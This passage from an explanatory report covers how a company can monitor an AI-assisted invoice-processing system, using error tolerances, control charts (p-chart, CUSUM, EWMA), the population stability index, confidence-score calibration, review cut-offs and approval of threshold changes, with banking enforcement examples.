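The company needs both because each misses problems that the other catches. If a better prompt had cut the error rate to 0.5%, a later rise to 1.5% would triple the number of wrong invoices and probably point to a fault, yet still be within the 2% tolerance. If the baseline error rate were instead a steady 5%, the statistical limit, calculated with the formula below, would be 8.3%, and the company could post a thousand wrong invoices a month without an alert.

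A company can calculate a tolerance from the cost of reviews and errors. If a review costs $2 and a missed error costs $50 on average, automatic posting becomes more expensive than review once more than 4% of automatically posted invoices are wrong (2 ÷ 50), assuming reviewers would catch every error. An insurer would also have to consider the harm to people whose valid claims it rejects. A rate may be the wrong kind of tolerance where the law is strict. For example, a single payment to a supplier under sanctions can be illegal, so the company needs an alert for each such case.

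Official guidance lets companies set their own thresholds. The Federal Reserve, for example, refers to performance thresholds that the bank itself has established. Emett and colleagues expect organizations to rely increasingly on several tolerances at once, including ones for accuracy, data leakage, bias and how often the model changes. Separate tolerances make sense because good accuracy does not make up for leaked bank details.

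A weekly sample is too small to check a 2% tolerance precisely, but the company can combine the samples from a quarter. Thirteen weeks give 5,200 checked invoices. If the true error rate were 2%, the combined sample would contain 104 errors on average, and would contain 122 or more less than 5% of the time. A count that high is therefore good evidence that the process is outside its tolerance. The company also needs a faster check, because a quarter is too long to wait to detect a serious fault.

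### The control chart for an error rate

The usual tool is a control chart, a graph of successive readings with limits calculated from the baseline. For an error rate it is called a p-chart, and its upper limit is:

p + 3 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

Here p is the baseline error rate and n is the number of invoices checked. The square root is the standard error, which measures how much the rate in a sample varies by chance. With p = 2% and n = 400, the standard error is 0.7 percentage points and the limit is 4.1%, or 16.4 invoices with errors, so a week with 17 raises an alert.

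If the true rate is still 2%, the chance of 17 or more errors is 0.34% a week, or about one false alarm every 300 weeks. If the rate has doubled to 4%, the weekly chance of an alert is 43%. The average wait is 2.3 weeks, with a 10% chance of going four weeks without an alert. A rise to 3% is much harder to detect. The weekly chance of an alert is 9.8%, the average wait is ten weeks, and there is about a one in four chance of going three months without an alert. At 20,000 invoices a month, ten weeks at 3% instead of 2% means roughly 470 extra wrong invoices.

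Three standard errors is only a convention. *Constructing Charts for Proportion Nonconforming (p Charts)*, a software manual page, gives it as the default, but users can instead choose an acceptable probability of a false alarm. A company that accepted a 1% chance each week could set the threshold at 16 errors, where the actual chance is 0.76%.

Choosing the probability first also lets the chart signal an unusually low error rate. The standard chart can't do this, because three standard errors below 2% is a negative number. At a 2% error rate, the probability of one error or none in 400 is only 0.28%, slightly lower than the probability of 17 or more. As with a falling override rate, the cause could be a better system or less careful checking, and the company would want to know which.

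The formula assumes that the error rate varies only because of chance in drawing the sample. That seems reasonable for the baseline weeks, whose standard deviation of 2.6 errors is close to the 2.8 that the formula implies. It would be less reasonable if an AI grader checked all 4,600 or so invoices each week, because the standard error would shrink to 0.2 points and the limit to 2.6%, and an ordinary month-end could push the rate past that limit. With samples that large, it is safer to calculate the limit from the actual spread of the weekly rates in the baseline.

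With small samples, by contrast, a large increase in the error rate can go undetected. For 100 invoices in one language, the threshold is seven errors, and a doubling of the error rate to 4% triggers an alert in only 11% of weeks.

The baseline rate is also an estimate. If the company estimated it at 2% but the true rate was 2.4%, the threshold of 17 would produce an alert about once a year without any change in the process. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a textbook chapter, describes the same problem for measurements such as length or weight. When engineers estimate the standard deviation from 25 small groups of readings, the estimate is too low about half the time, which makes the limits too narrow. One remedy is to widen the limits until the false-alarm rate is acceptable for 90% of the baselines that could have arisen by chance. In the chapter's example, this increases the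 multiplier used to set the limits from 2.94 to 3.38 and delays detection only slightly.

### A warning level and a stop level

An alert can ask someone to investigate, or it can stop automatic posting. Stopping disrupts the business more, so it should require stronger evidence or a more serious problem. The invoice company could set its warning level at 17 errors, because that many suggests a change. If management will not run the process at an error rate above 4%, the stop level could be 24 errors in 400. The 95% confidence interval then starts at 4.1%, so the company can be fairly sure that the true rate is above 4%.

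The table gives the chance of reaching each number of errors in one week. It includes 14 errors, the threshold at two standard errors, for comparison.

| Errors in 400 | True rate 2% | 3% | 4% | 8% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 3.3% | 32% | 73% | Over 99% |
| 17 (warning) | 0.34% | 9.8% | 43% | Over 99% |
| 24 (stop) | Under 0.001% | 0.1% | 3.4% | 95% |

A threshold of 14 would detect a rise to 3% in about three weeks instead of ten, but would cause one or two false alarms a year. For a single measure, that is a good trade-off. The stop level almost never halts a healthy process, but it would take many weeks to react to a true rate of 4%, so the person who receives a warning must be able to stop posting without waiting for the stop level. If stopping causes little disruption, for instance because the company can send one supplier's invoices to the review queue and keep posting the rest,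 there is little reason to wait for 24 errors.

### Adding up small increases

A p-chart tests each week separately. Three successive weeks with 13, 14 and 15 errors would be very unusual at a true rate of 2%, but none reaches the alert threshold of 17. A cumulative-sum (CUSUM) chart keeps a running total of how far the readings have exceeded a reference value.

For counts of errors, *Time Weighted Control Charts* gives a method that James Lucas published in 1985. The company chooses an acceptable average count, μa, and a higher one that it wants to detect quickly, μd. The reference value k is:

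k = (μd − μa) ÷ ln(μd/μa)

Suppose staff split the weekly 400 into two batches of 200. An error rate of 2% means an average of four errors per batch, and 3% means six. The formula gives (6 − 4) ÷ ln(1.5) = 4.9, which rounds to 5. After each batch, staff add the number of errors to the running total and subtract 5, resetting the total to zero if it falls below zero. They raise an alert when the total exceeds a decision limit, here 10.

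| Batch | Errors | Errors minus 5 | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | −1 | 0 |
| 2 | 6 | +1 | 1 |
| 3 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 8 | +3 | 4 |
| 5 | 4 | −1 | 3 |
| 6 | 7 | +2 | 5 |
| 7 | 9 | +4 | 9 |
| 8 | 6 | +1 | 10 |
| 9 | 8 | +3 | 13 |

The CUSUM total passes 10 at the ninth batch, in the fifth week. An ordinary chart for these batches would not have raised an alert, because it needed 11 errors in a single batch and the highest count was nine. The total was last at zero after batch 1, so the change probably began around batch 2. Dividing the final total of 13 by the eight batches since batch 1 and adding back the reference value of 5 gives an estimated current level of 6.6 errors per batch, or 3.3%.

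The chapter gives average run lengths for this design, meaning the average number of batches before an alert. The run length should be long while the process is unchanged and short after it changes. At a true rate of 2%, the CUSUM produces a false alarm every 422 batches on average, compared with 352 for the ordinary chart. It detects a rise to 3% after an average of 9.7 batches instead of 23.5, or about five weeks instead of twelve, and a rise to 2.5% after 30 batches instead of 73. The ordinary chart is slightly faster only when the rate jumps to 5%, taking 2.4 batches compared with 2.6.

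After the company repairs a fault, it can start the total at half the decision limit in case the repair has not worked. With this head start, the CUSUM detects a rate of 3% after 6.1 batches, while false alarms become only a little more frequent, at one every 398 batches.

The CUSUM's advantage over an ordinary chart can be smaller. The chapter also describes a Motorola factory that counted a certain kind of break in samples of 16 wire connections. The CUSUM's expected delay there was only 7% shorter than the ordinary chart's, although it also had fewer false alarms. On data from one machine, the CUSUM signaled at the tenth sample and the ordinary chart at the fourteenth.

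### Weighted averages

An exponentially weighted moving average, or EWMA, also uses past readings but gives the recent ones more weight. Each new value is a mixture of the latest reading and the previous average:

new average = w × latest reading + (1 − w) × previous average

The weight w is between 0 and 1. With w = 0.2 and a baseline of eight errors in 400, suppose the next five weeks have 12, 11, 14, 13 and 12 errors. The first average is 0.2 × 12 + 0.8 × 8 = 8.8. The following ones are 9.2, 10.2, 10.8 and 11.0. For counts, the limit is approximately:

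baseline count + 3 × √(w × baseline count ÷ (2 − w))

This comes to 10.8, or 10.83 before rounding. The fourth average is 10.75 and the fifth is 11.00, so the alert comes in the fifth week.

A small weight makes the chart draw on many past readings, so it behaves like a CUSUM, while a weight of 1 makes it an ordinary control chart. According to SAS's *EWMACHART Statement*, a manual page for statistics software, an EWMA behaves similarly to a simple moving average of m readings when w = 2/(m + 1). A weight of 0.2 is therefore roughly equivalent to a nine-week average.

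The table compares average run lengths for the three kinds of chart, as published in *Time Weighted Control Charts* and by the statistics packages SAS and JMP. The figures apply to normally distributed measurements and charts that look for changes in both directions. The EWMA has a weight of 0.25. The second column gives the approximate error rate after the shift, based on a standard deviation of 0.7 percentage points for the weekly sample of 400.

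| Shift, in standard deviations | Error rate | Ordinary chart | CUSUM | EWMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0% | 370 | 465 | 503 |
| 0.25 | 2.2% | 281 | 139 | 171 |
| 0.5 | 2.35% | 155 | 38 | 48 |
| 1 | 2.7% | 44 | 10.4 | 11.2 |
| 2 | 3.4% | 6.3 | 4.0 | 3.6 |
| 3 | 4.1% | 2.0 | 2.6 | 2.3 |

With weekly readings, the ordinary chart would take almost three years to detect a shift of half a standard deviation, while the CUSUM would take about nine months. The difference between the CUSUM and the EWMA is too small to matter much. An EWMA is easier to explain because its value is an estimate of the current level, while a CUSUM gives a better idea of when the change began. Either works best alongside an ordinary chart, which finds large jumps fastest.

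A CUSUM is most efficient at the size of shift it was designed to detect. *Statistical Process Control* (Bourazas, 2026) states that a reference value halfway between the old and new averages detects that shift faster than any other chart with the same average time between false alarms. So the company should first decide how large an increase would matter. Even the CUSUM takes 139 weeks to detect a shift to 2.2%, but that shift adds only about 35 wrong invoices a month, so designing a chart to find it would waste effort.

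Companies that want a formal reference for their procedures can use the ISO standard on cumulative-sum charts, which covers both measurements and counts, according to iTeh Standards' *Control charts*.

SAS repeats a caution from the statistician Stephen Crowder that a long average run length does not rule out an early false alarm. A p-chart with one false alarm every 300 weeks on average still has a 16% chance of producing one in its first year. If the false alarm comes in the first month, people may conclude that the chart is useless.

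### The population stability index

Control charts track one number at a time. To compare a whole distribution with its baseline, such as the share of invoices in each band of confidence scores, banks and many other companies use the population stability index (PSI). It is calculated from the share of cases in each band now, a, and in the baseline, e:

PSI = Σ (a − e) × ln(a/e)

Suppose 80% of invoices had high confidence scores in the baseline, 15% medium and 5% low, and the shares are now 70%, 20% and 10%.

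- High band: (0.70 − 0.80) × ln(0.70/0.80) = 0.013
- Medium band: (0.20 − 0.15) × ln(0.20/0.15) = 0.014
- Low band: (0.10 − 0.05) × ln(0.10/0.05) = 0.035

The total is 0.06. Under the usual rule, a value below 0.1 means no important change, 0.1 to 0.25 a moderate change, and more than 0.25 a major one. The process would therefore count as stable, although the number of low-confidence invoices has doubled from 1,000 to 2,000 a month. The index is even less sensitive to changes in smaller bands. A band that doubled from 1% to 2% would add only 0.007.

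The cut-offs come from credit scoring, where banks check whether new loan applicants resemble the people whose data was used to build the scoring model. The index is a form of a measure that Solomon Kullback and Richard Leibler introduced in 1951 for comparing two distributions. Writers on the subject usually cite Naeem Siddiqi's 2006 textbook on credit scorecards for the practical rules. *A proposed simulation technique for population stability testing in credit risk scorecards* (2022) cites both the textbook and Kullback and Leibler's work. Siddiqi also gives a rule of thumb for the "information value", which uses the same formula to measure how well a characteristic separates good borrowers from bad ones. That rule also has a boundary at 0.1. Neither PSI cut-off is based on the harm a missed change would do or on a chosen rate of false alarms.

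du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023), in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures*, call the index "something of an industry standard" but find such rules of thumb hard to justify statistically. One reason is that chance affects the index more in small samples and with more bands. When the two distributions are close, the index is roughly the chi-squared statistic, a standard measure of the difference between observed and expected counts, divided by the number of cases. With three bands and no real change, it exceeds about 6/n in 5% of samples. For 100 invoices that is 0.06, so the value in the example could almost be chance. For 20,000 it is 0.0003. With ten bands and only 100 invoices, the index would exceed 0.1 by chance in roughly a third of samples. If a band is empty, the index has no finite value at all.

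A company can set the limit by simulation, as described by du Pisanie and colleagues. It draws many random samples from the baseline distribution, each the same size as the current one, and calculates the index for each. Setting the limit at the value that only 5% of these samples exceed gives a 5% false-alarm rate. This limit suits the sample size, unlike the fixed 0.1, but it does not show whether a change is harmful.

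The index has other limitations. In an example from du Pisanie and colleagues, a new lender enters the market and makes a credit enquiry about everyone. A score that treats several recent enquiries as a sign of risk will then rate people as riskier, although they are as likely to repay as before. The index would show a change but would not distinguish it from a real change in the population. Bands can also hide changes within them. If most confidence scores fell from 0.99 to 0.96 and the top band started at 0.95, the share of scores in each band would stay the same. The review therefore recommends testing the original values as well as the bands.

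A simpler approach for the invoice company would be to put a separate limit on the share of low-confidence invoices, because those are the most likely to be wrong or to need a person. The PSI can then serve as a general check on the rest of the distribution.

### Significant but unimportant changes

A significance test calculates how likely a difference at least as large as the observed one would be if nothing had changed. In large samples, as with the supply-chain models described earlier, even trivial changes produce a probability below 5%, which people often treat as proof of a problem.

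For example, suppose scans normally make up 10% of the 20,000 invoices and one month the figure is 10.5%. The standard error is 0.21 percentage points, so a difference this large would occur by chance less than 2% of the time, and the test would flag it. But with the error rates used earlier, 1% for PDFs and 11% for scans, the 100 additional scans would raise the overall error rate only from 2% to 2.05%, or by ten invoices a month. In a sample of 400, the same half-point difference would be far from significant, because the test result depends on the number of invoices as well as the size of the change.

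du Pisanie and colleagues suggest two alternatives for large samples. One is an effect size, which measures how big a difference is without growing just because there are more cases. The other is the overlapping statistic, the share that two distributions have in common. One can calculate it by adding up the smaller of the two shares in each band. For the confidence scores above, this is 70% + 15% + 5% = 90%, which means that a tenth of the invoices would have to change bands to restore the baseline. A manager can understand that figure without any training in statistics, though someone still has to decide how much overlap is enough.

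For most input and output measures, the best threshold is therefore the smallest change that would matter to the business. The company can estimate it from the effect on errors or workload, as in the scans example. If a rise of 0.2 percentage points in the error rate is worth investigating, the threshold for the share of scans would be 12%, an increase of two points. A significance test is useful mainly for small segments, where a change of that size could easily be due to chance.

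### False alarms from many measures

A limit that works well for one measure can produce too many alerts when a company applies it to dozens. For a measure that follows a normal distribution, the chance of a reading more than three standard deviations above or below the average is 0.27%. If software checks 30 such measures once every working day, it takes 7,500 readings in a year of 250 days, and about 20 of them will raise an alert even if the process never changes. If the measures are independent, at least one false alarm will occur on about 8% of days.

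Dividing each measure by language or supplier increases the number of false alarms. Thirty measures for each of eight languages would produce about 160 a year. When measures are related, such as the share of low confidence scores and the share of invoices sent to review, the expected total stays the same but the alerts arrive in clusters. Several alerts on the same morning can look like independent confirmation of a problem when they have a single, harmless cause.

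The company could reduce the 20 false alarms to two by widening every limit from 3 standard deviations to about 3.65. The average time to detect a shift of two standard deviations would then rise from about 6 days to 20. Reading the measures weekly instead would reduce false alarms to about four a year, but a broken data feed might go unnoticed for days.

A better approach is to ask what anyone would do about each alert.

 

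A few measures, such as errors in the checked sample, missing fields and the share of invoices posted without review, should have their own alerts because staff need to act when any of them changes. The others can stay on the dashboard for staff to consult during an investigation. The mix of languages, for example, can help explain a rise in errors, but a change in the mix alone rarely requires action.

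### Waiting for a second breach

Another way to reduce false alarms is to wait until a measure has crossed its threshold more than once. In one of Emett and colleagues' examples, a company uses a model to forecast sales from past sales and economic data. The company retrains the model or returns to an earlier version when the difference between forecast and actual sales exceeds the tolerance for two consecutive periods. Similarly, under the Federal Reserve's guidance, a model may need changes after "material errors or persistent deviations" outside the bank's thresholds, though the guidance does not define how long a deviation must last to be persistent.

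The effect of such a rule depends on whether the company also changes the threshold. The table gives the average number of weeks before an alert for three rules applied to the weekly sample of 400.

| Rule | True rate 2% | 3% | 4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 or more errors once | 297 | 10.2 | 2.3 |
| 17 or more in two consecutive weeks | About 88,600 | 114 | 7.6 |
| 13 or more in two consecutive weeks | 278 | 7.9 | 2.7 |

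Requiring two breaches of the original threshold produces a false alarm only once every 1,700 years on average, but it takes more than two years to detect a rise to 3%. If the company lowers the threshold to 13 and still requires two breaches, false alarms are about as frequent as under the original rule, and the company detects a rise to 3% about two weeks sooner but a rise to 4% slightly later. A repeated-breach rule is therefore worth using only with a lower threshold.

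These calculations assume that each week's sample is independent of the last, which is often untrue of forecasts. If an unexpected strike reduces sales in March and April, both forecasts will be too high for the same reason, and the second breach adds little evidence that the model has deteriorated. The rule also causes a delay of at least two periods, which is two months for a monthly forecast. That is too long for a serious fault, so the stop level should apply after a single reading.

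In Emett and colleagues' expense-monitoring example, the company retrains the model after a single month in which precision or recall falls below a set threshold. Precision is the share of flagged expenses that really are a problem, and recall is the share of all problem expenses that the model flags. Whether one month is enough depends on the number of cases. Suppose the model flags 60 expenses a month, its true precision is 80% and the threshold is 75%. Measured precision would fall below the threshold by chance in about 13% of months, or about three times in two years. With 600 flags a month, this would almost never happen. Recall is harder to measure because the company must also check expenses that the model did not flag.

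Some companies add rules that look for patterns, such as seven readings in a row on the same side of the average. These rules find small shifts sooner but cause more false alarms. If a measure is equally likely to be above or below its average, such a run occurs by chance every 127 readings on average. The usual limits alone produce a false alarm every 370 readings, and adding this rule increases that to roughly one every 95. *Time Weighted Control Charts* recommends a CUSUM or EWMA instead for this reason.

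### Limiting false alarms over the life of a system

All of these charts will eventually produce a false alarm if the company uses them for long enough. Sequential tests can instead limit the chance that a false alarm ever occurs. Such a test can be viewed as a series of bets against the claim that the error rate is still 2%.

The company starts with an imaginary $1. Each week it calculates how likely that week's number of errors would be if the error rate were 4%, divides that by how likely it would be at 2%, and multiplies its money by the result. With eight errors in 400, the money shrinks to about 8% of its previous value. With 16, it grows about 24-fold. If the true rate is 2%, the average multiplier is exactly 1, and a theorem by the mathematician Jean Ville guarantees that the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 1 in 20. The company can therefore check every week for years and raise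 an alert at $20, with a total false-alarm risk of at most 5%.

This guarantee can make detection slow after a long good period. After ten ordinary weeks with eight errors each, almost nothing remains of the original dollar. If the error rate then doubled and every sample contained 16 errors, the money would take nine weeks to reach $20, whereas an ordinary p-chart would detect the change in a little over two weeks on average. A CUSUM avoids this problem by resetting its total to zero whenever it would become negative, so a long good period cannot hide a later fault, but it lacks the lifetime guarantee. Bourazas notes that the two methods are connected. In this example, the logarithm of the weekly multiplier is proportional to the number of errors minus 11.6, which is almost the same as the reference value in Lucas's formula for a rise from 8 errors to 16.

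On input measures, neither method prevents false alarms from real but harmless changes. Nguyen and colleagues' method is meant to limit those alarms. For a process like the invoice example, where people can check a sample every week, a CUSUM with an occasional false alarm is probably the better choice. A lifetime guarantee is more attractive when an alert triggers something disruptive, such as withdrawing a model from use.

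## Deciding which individual outputs a person must review

An alert about the overall error rate arrives only after the company has posted the invoices, so the company also needs a rule for deciding, before posting, which invoices a person must see. Usually the rule is a cut-off on the confidence score. Invoices that score below it go to the review queue, and the system posts the rest automatically. Some systems produce a risk score instead, such as the estimated chance that a payment is fraudulent, and send the high-scoring items to a person.

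A stricter cut-off means fewer wrong postings and more reviews. The right balance depends on what reviews and errors cost.

### The cost rule

Suppose a review costs $4, a wrong invoice in the books costs $150 on average, and reviewers catch 70% of the errors in front of them. (How often reviewers really catch errors is a separate question, which the next section takes up.) If an invoice has a probability p of being wrong, posting it without review costs p × $150 on average. Reviewing it costs $4 plus p × 30% × $150, because reviewers miss 30% of errors. The review therefore saves p × 70% × $150 and is worthwhile when that exceeds $4. In general, a person should review an invoice when:

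chance of error > review cost ÷ (cost of an error × share of errors the reviewer catches)

In the example, the cut-off is 4 ÷ (150 × 0.7), or 3.8%. If the scores are accurate, that corresponds to a confidence score of 0.962. If the reviewer caught every error, the cut-off would be 4 ÷ 150, or 2.7%. Fewer reviews are worthwhile when the reviewer is less careful, because each one prevents less harm, although training the reviewer may be a better solution.

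Reviewers can also introduce errors. If they wrongly change 0.5% of the correct invoices they see, and each mistake also costs $150, the cut-off rises to about 4.5%. The cut-off also depends heavily on the cost of an error, which is usually the hardest figure to estimate. At $75 per error, the cut-off would be 7.6%, and at $300 it would be 1.9%.

The rule applies to each invoice, not to the average across invoices. If the company lowered its confidence cut-off until 3.8% of all automatic postings were wrong, the invoices just above the cut-off would be wrong much more often, and reviewing them would have saved money.

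### Cases that need a person whatever the score

For a large invoice, where an error might cost $3,000 on average, the cost rule gives a cut-off of 0.19%. Few companies could show that their scores distinguish an error rate of 0.1% from one of 0.3%. Even to show that the rate for a single group of invoices is below 0.19%, a company would need to re-check almost 1,600 of them without finding an error. It is simpler to have a person review every invoice above a certain amount.

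Other cases also need a person regardless of the score:

| Type of case | Why a high score is not enough |
|---|---|
| Large amount | One error can cost more than hundreds of reviews |
| New supplier or invoice template | Nobody has yet compared the scores with results for that layout |
| Changed bank details | The system can read a fraudulent invoice perfectly |
| Legal effect, such as rejecting an insurance claim | The harm falls on the customer, and the law may require a human decision |
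| Breach of a company policy | The score measures whether the reading is right, not whether the payment is allowed |

Emett and colleagues use both kinds of rule in their example of a generative AI agent that reconciles accounts (checks that two sets of records agree). The agent posts a match automatically only if its confidence exceeds a validated threshold and the match triggers no policy exception. Everything else goes to a queue, with enough context for a reviewer to make a decision.

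One recommendation for new templates is review by two people before production use. In the accompanying example, an extraction tool misread a supplier's discount terms. The team then began flagging new template types automatically and introduced a quarterly "template review day" to check accuracy for all active suppliers.

### Checking whether the scores are accurate

The cost rule needs a probability of error, and a confidence score may not provide one. Scores are calibrated if they match actual accuracy, so that about 97 of every 100 invoices scored 0.97 are right. To check this, staff can group invoices into score bands, re-check a random sample from each band against the original documents, and compare the number of errors with the number the scores imply. The table shows possible results.

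| Score band | Average score | Invoices checked | Errors expected | Errors found | Error rate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 to 1.00 | 0.995 | 400 | 2 | 3 | 0.75% (0.3% to 2.2%) |
| 0.97 to 0.99 | 0.98 | 400 | 8 | 10 | 2.5% (1.4% to 4.5%) |
| 0.95 to 0.97 | 0.96 | 400 | 16 | 24 | 6.0% (4.1% to 8.8%) |
| 0.90 to 0.95 | 0.93 | 400 | 28 | 44 | 11.0% (8.3% to 14.4%) |

The company should raise its confidence cut-off for posting invoices from 0.962, which takes the scores at face value, to 0.97. Invoices scored between 0.95 and 0.97 have an error rate of about 6%, and even the lower end of the interval is above the 3.8% error cut-off. The band from 0.97 to 0.99 is probably safe to post, but its interval extends above 3.8%, so staff should keep checking it.

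The expected calibration error is a common summary of such a table. It is the average gap between the scores and the results, weighted by the number of cases in each band. It can be misleading for choosing a cut-off because most invoices have very high scores, so the average can be small even if the scores near the cut-off are very inaccurate. It also changes with the choice of bands.

Calibrated scores can still fail to show which invoices need review. If 2% of invoices are wrong and the system gives every invoice a score of 0.98, the scores are perfectly calibrated, but no cut-off can separate the wrong invoices from the right ones. The company should check scans and PDFs separately, as with the baseline.

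### Confidence that language models state

The easiest way to get a confidence score from a language model is to ask how sure it is. The best recent test of these answers is *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which gave 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions, three times each, and asked for an answer and the probability that it was right. The questions covered spatial reasoning, precise calculations, recall of specific words from books, and facts that a model had no way of knowing.

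The main measure was the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the result (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one). Lower scores are better. Someone who guesses among four options and always states 25% gets 0.1875 on average, and five of the 15 models did worse. The best two, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, both scored 0.103. The one human volunteer, who had internet access and a minute per question, scored 0.105.

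The comparison with guessing doesn't measure calibration alone, because the Brier score also depends on how well a model separates the questions it can answer from those it can't. A model that was right 60% of the time and always stated 60% would be perfectly calibrated and still score 0.24. However, a perfectly calibrated model cannot have an expected score above 0.25, so Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's score of 0.367 is clear evidence of poor calibration. Almost all of its stated probabilities were either around 25% or between 80% and 100%.

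That result is relevant because a company with 20,000 invoices a month may well choose a small, cheap model. Within each family and generation, the larger models had better Brier scores. These results are a reason for a company to test its own system, but they cannot replace that test, because quiz questions are very different from invoices and newer models may do better.

The problem can be more extreme in even smaller models. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) cites research on models with three to nine billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). These models gave confidence scores near the maximum more than 90% of the time, whether their answers were right or wrong. With such scores, almost any cut-off would let nearly every invoice through.

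The position paper *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues that a model's stated confidence is just more generated text, based on how people express confidence rather than how often the model is right. Research on the inner workings of models suggests that they contain better information about their accuracy than their stated confidence conveys. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found a well-calibrated signal of accuracy inside the models it tested, but their stated confidence was almost unrelated to it. *Wired for Overconfidence* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) traced inflated confidence in two models to a small set of internal components and improved calibration by adjusting them.

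A company that rents a model from a vendor usually can't make such adjustments. It may be able to get the probabilities the model assigned to each piece of text it produced, though many vendors restrict access to them. *Distilling Self-Consistency* reports that a measure based on these probabilities separates right from wrong answers substantially better than stated confidence does. But the probabilities cover only the model's own step, so a digit that the OCR software misread can still get a high score.

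The company can use re-checked documents to correct scores from any source. The simplest method is to replace each score with the error rate measured for its band, so that an invoice with a score of 0.96 counts as having a 6% chance of being wrong. Another is temperature scaling, which divides the model's internal scores by a single number chosen to make the resulting probabilities fit the known answers. Staff should test either correction on documents they did not use to calculate it, and repeat the test whenever the company sets a new baseline.

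### Sampling the cases nobody reviewed

Reviewers never see the automatic postings, so the company also has to re-check a random sample of those, preferably using people who cannot see the score.

A sample with no errors does not show that the error rate is zero. If staff re-check 300 automatic postings and the true error rate is 1%, the chance that they find no errors is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. An error-free sample of that size therefore shows, at 95% confidence, only that the true rate is below about 1%. With 12,400 automatic postings a month, a 1% rate would mean about 124 wrong invoices. In general, the highest plausible rate after n checks without an error is about 3 ÷ n, so showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 error-free checks.

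The same calculation helps decide when a new template can leave mandatory review. Seventy-eight invoices in a row without an error are enough to show the error rate is below 3.8%. A supplier that sends 300 invoices a month would reach that number in a little over a week, but one that sends two a month would need more than three years. The company could either keep reviewing small suppliers or assess those with similar layouts as a group.

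If the software posts 62% of invoices, the weekly sample of 400 contains about 248 automatic postings, but most of those will have very high scores. Staff should check extra invoices just above the cut-off, where errors are more likely, and weight the results when estimating the overall error rate.

Banks face the same problem with money-laundering alerts, most of which turn out to be harmless. *Insights for Design, Implementation and Optimisation of Transaction Monitoring Systems* (2024), a report by Hong Kong's banking supervisor, the HKMA, describes a bank that built a machine-learning model to give each alert a second risk score. Investigators review the high-risk alerts, and the system dismisses the low-risk ones, subject to checks on a sample. The bank tracks the percentage of alerts wrongly dismissed, which it could not estimate without those checks.

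In May 2026, the US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, announced an order against Community Federal Savings Bank in New York (OCC, 2026). According to the *Consent Order*, the bank's automated triage closed a very high percentage of all alerts, and faults in its logic, data and methodology led it to close alerts that should have gone to a person. The bank had also failed to adjust its alert thresholds adequately as its payment business grew. It neither admitted nor denied the findings. Someone has to investigate a sample of closed alerts to find out whether a high closing rate reflects faulty triage, because most alerts may be harmless.

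### Testing above and below the line

Banks have a standard method for checking whether a threshold is in the right place. *Rule Definition and Pre-Implementation Testing* (2021), guidance from the central bank of the United Arab Emirates (CBUAE), describes it as raising and lowering thresholds in a test environment and measuring the results. Investigators look at cases just above the threshold, which already produce alerts, and at cases just below it, which normally no one reviews.

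Suppose a bank investigates every account that receives more than $50,000 from abroad in a month. For above-the-line testing, investigators take 100 alerts for amounts between $50,000 and $60,000 and count how many turn out to be suspicious. For below-the-line testing, they take 100 accounts that received between $40,000 and $50,000 and investigate them as if they had triggered an alert. If they find almost nothing suspicious in either sample, the bank may be able to raise the threshold. If 15 of the 100 accounts below the line are suspicious, the bank should lower the threshold. If the bank tested only above the line, it could learn that its alerts are useful but not how many suspicious accounts fall below the threshold.

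*Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018), by the US Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), describes how U.S. Bank ran below-the-line tests for years and ignored the results. The bank had capped alerts from the six of its 22 detection rules that generated the most. In November 2011, its staff concluded that an average of 50% of the transactions tested below the line over the past year had led to a suspicious activity report, the form banks use to notify the authorities. Some employees wanted to lower the thresholds, but the bank stopped the tests in April 2012 instead.

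Prosecutors found that the bank had based the caps on the size of its staff instead of on risk (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charges Against U.S. Bancorp*). The parent company agreed to pay $528 million. When the bank later re-examined six months of transactions, it generated 24,179 additional alerts and filed 2,121 reports. That is about one report for every 11 alerts, a much lower rate than in the below-the-line tests, possibly because those tests covered transactions immediately below the limits. A bank can use such test results to decide whether to move a threshold a little, but should not assume that the same share of transactions further below it is suspicious.

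The cost rule does not transfer directly to money laundering, because a bank has a legal duty to report suspicious activity even if finding it costs more than the bank would lose. For invoices, staff can test the confidence cut-off by re-checking invoices on both sides of it and comparing the error rates with 3.8%. On the reviewed side, the override rate understates the error rate because reviewers miss some errors. If reviewers correct 3% of the invoices just below the cut-off and catch 70% of errors, the true error rate is about 4.3%. That is above 3.8%, so those invoices still belong in the review queue.

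### Who may change a threshold

A small change to a cut-off can move hundreds of invoices out of human review, and anyone with access to the settings can make it in seconds. In the reconciliation example, Emett and colleagues therefore require approval by more than one party, logged evidence, sampling after the change and regular monitoring of the model's behavior. They also recommend locking the configuration so that no one can change it before getting approval.

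At the invoice company, the head of accounts payable could propose a change and the risk function, which gains nothing from a shorter queue, could approve it. At one bank in the HKMA report, a committee that includes compliance, technology, operations and business staff approves changes based on an annual report about the alerts and their results, and records its reasons.

Emett and colleagues include a threshold register among the records a company should keep for this kind of automation. For each threshold, the register could list the current and earlier values, the reason and evidence for each change, who approved it, the model version and the next review date. An auditor can then compare the register with the system's log of changes.

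If the company wants to post more invoices automatically, people have already reviewed the ones affected, so staff can re-check a sample beforehand to estimate the true error rate. If it wants to review more invoices, nobody has looked at the ones affected, so staff must first check a sample of automatic postings.

Sampling after the change should concentrate on the cases it affected. Suppose a lower confidence cut-off adds 600 automatic postings a month. The ordinary weekly sample would include only about 12 of them, too few to show much. Re-checking 300 of the 600 in the first month would give a useful estimate of their error rate.

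Emett and colleagues also warn of "threshold creep leading to over-automation", but don't explain how it happens. One likely cause is a series of small changes that each look harmless. Suppose the company posts 12,400 invoices a month automatically, with an error rate of 1%, and lowers its confidence cut-off four times.

| Change | Invoices added | Wrong invoices among them | Error rate of all automatic postings |
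|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 1.0% |
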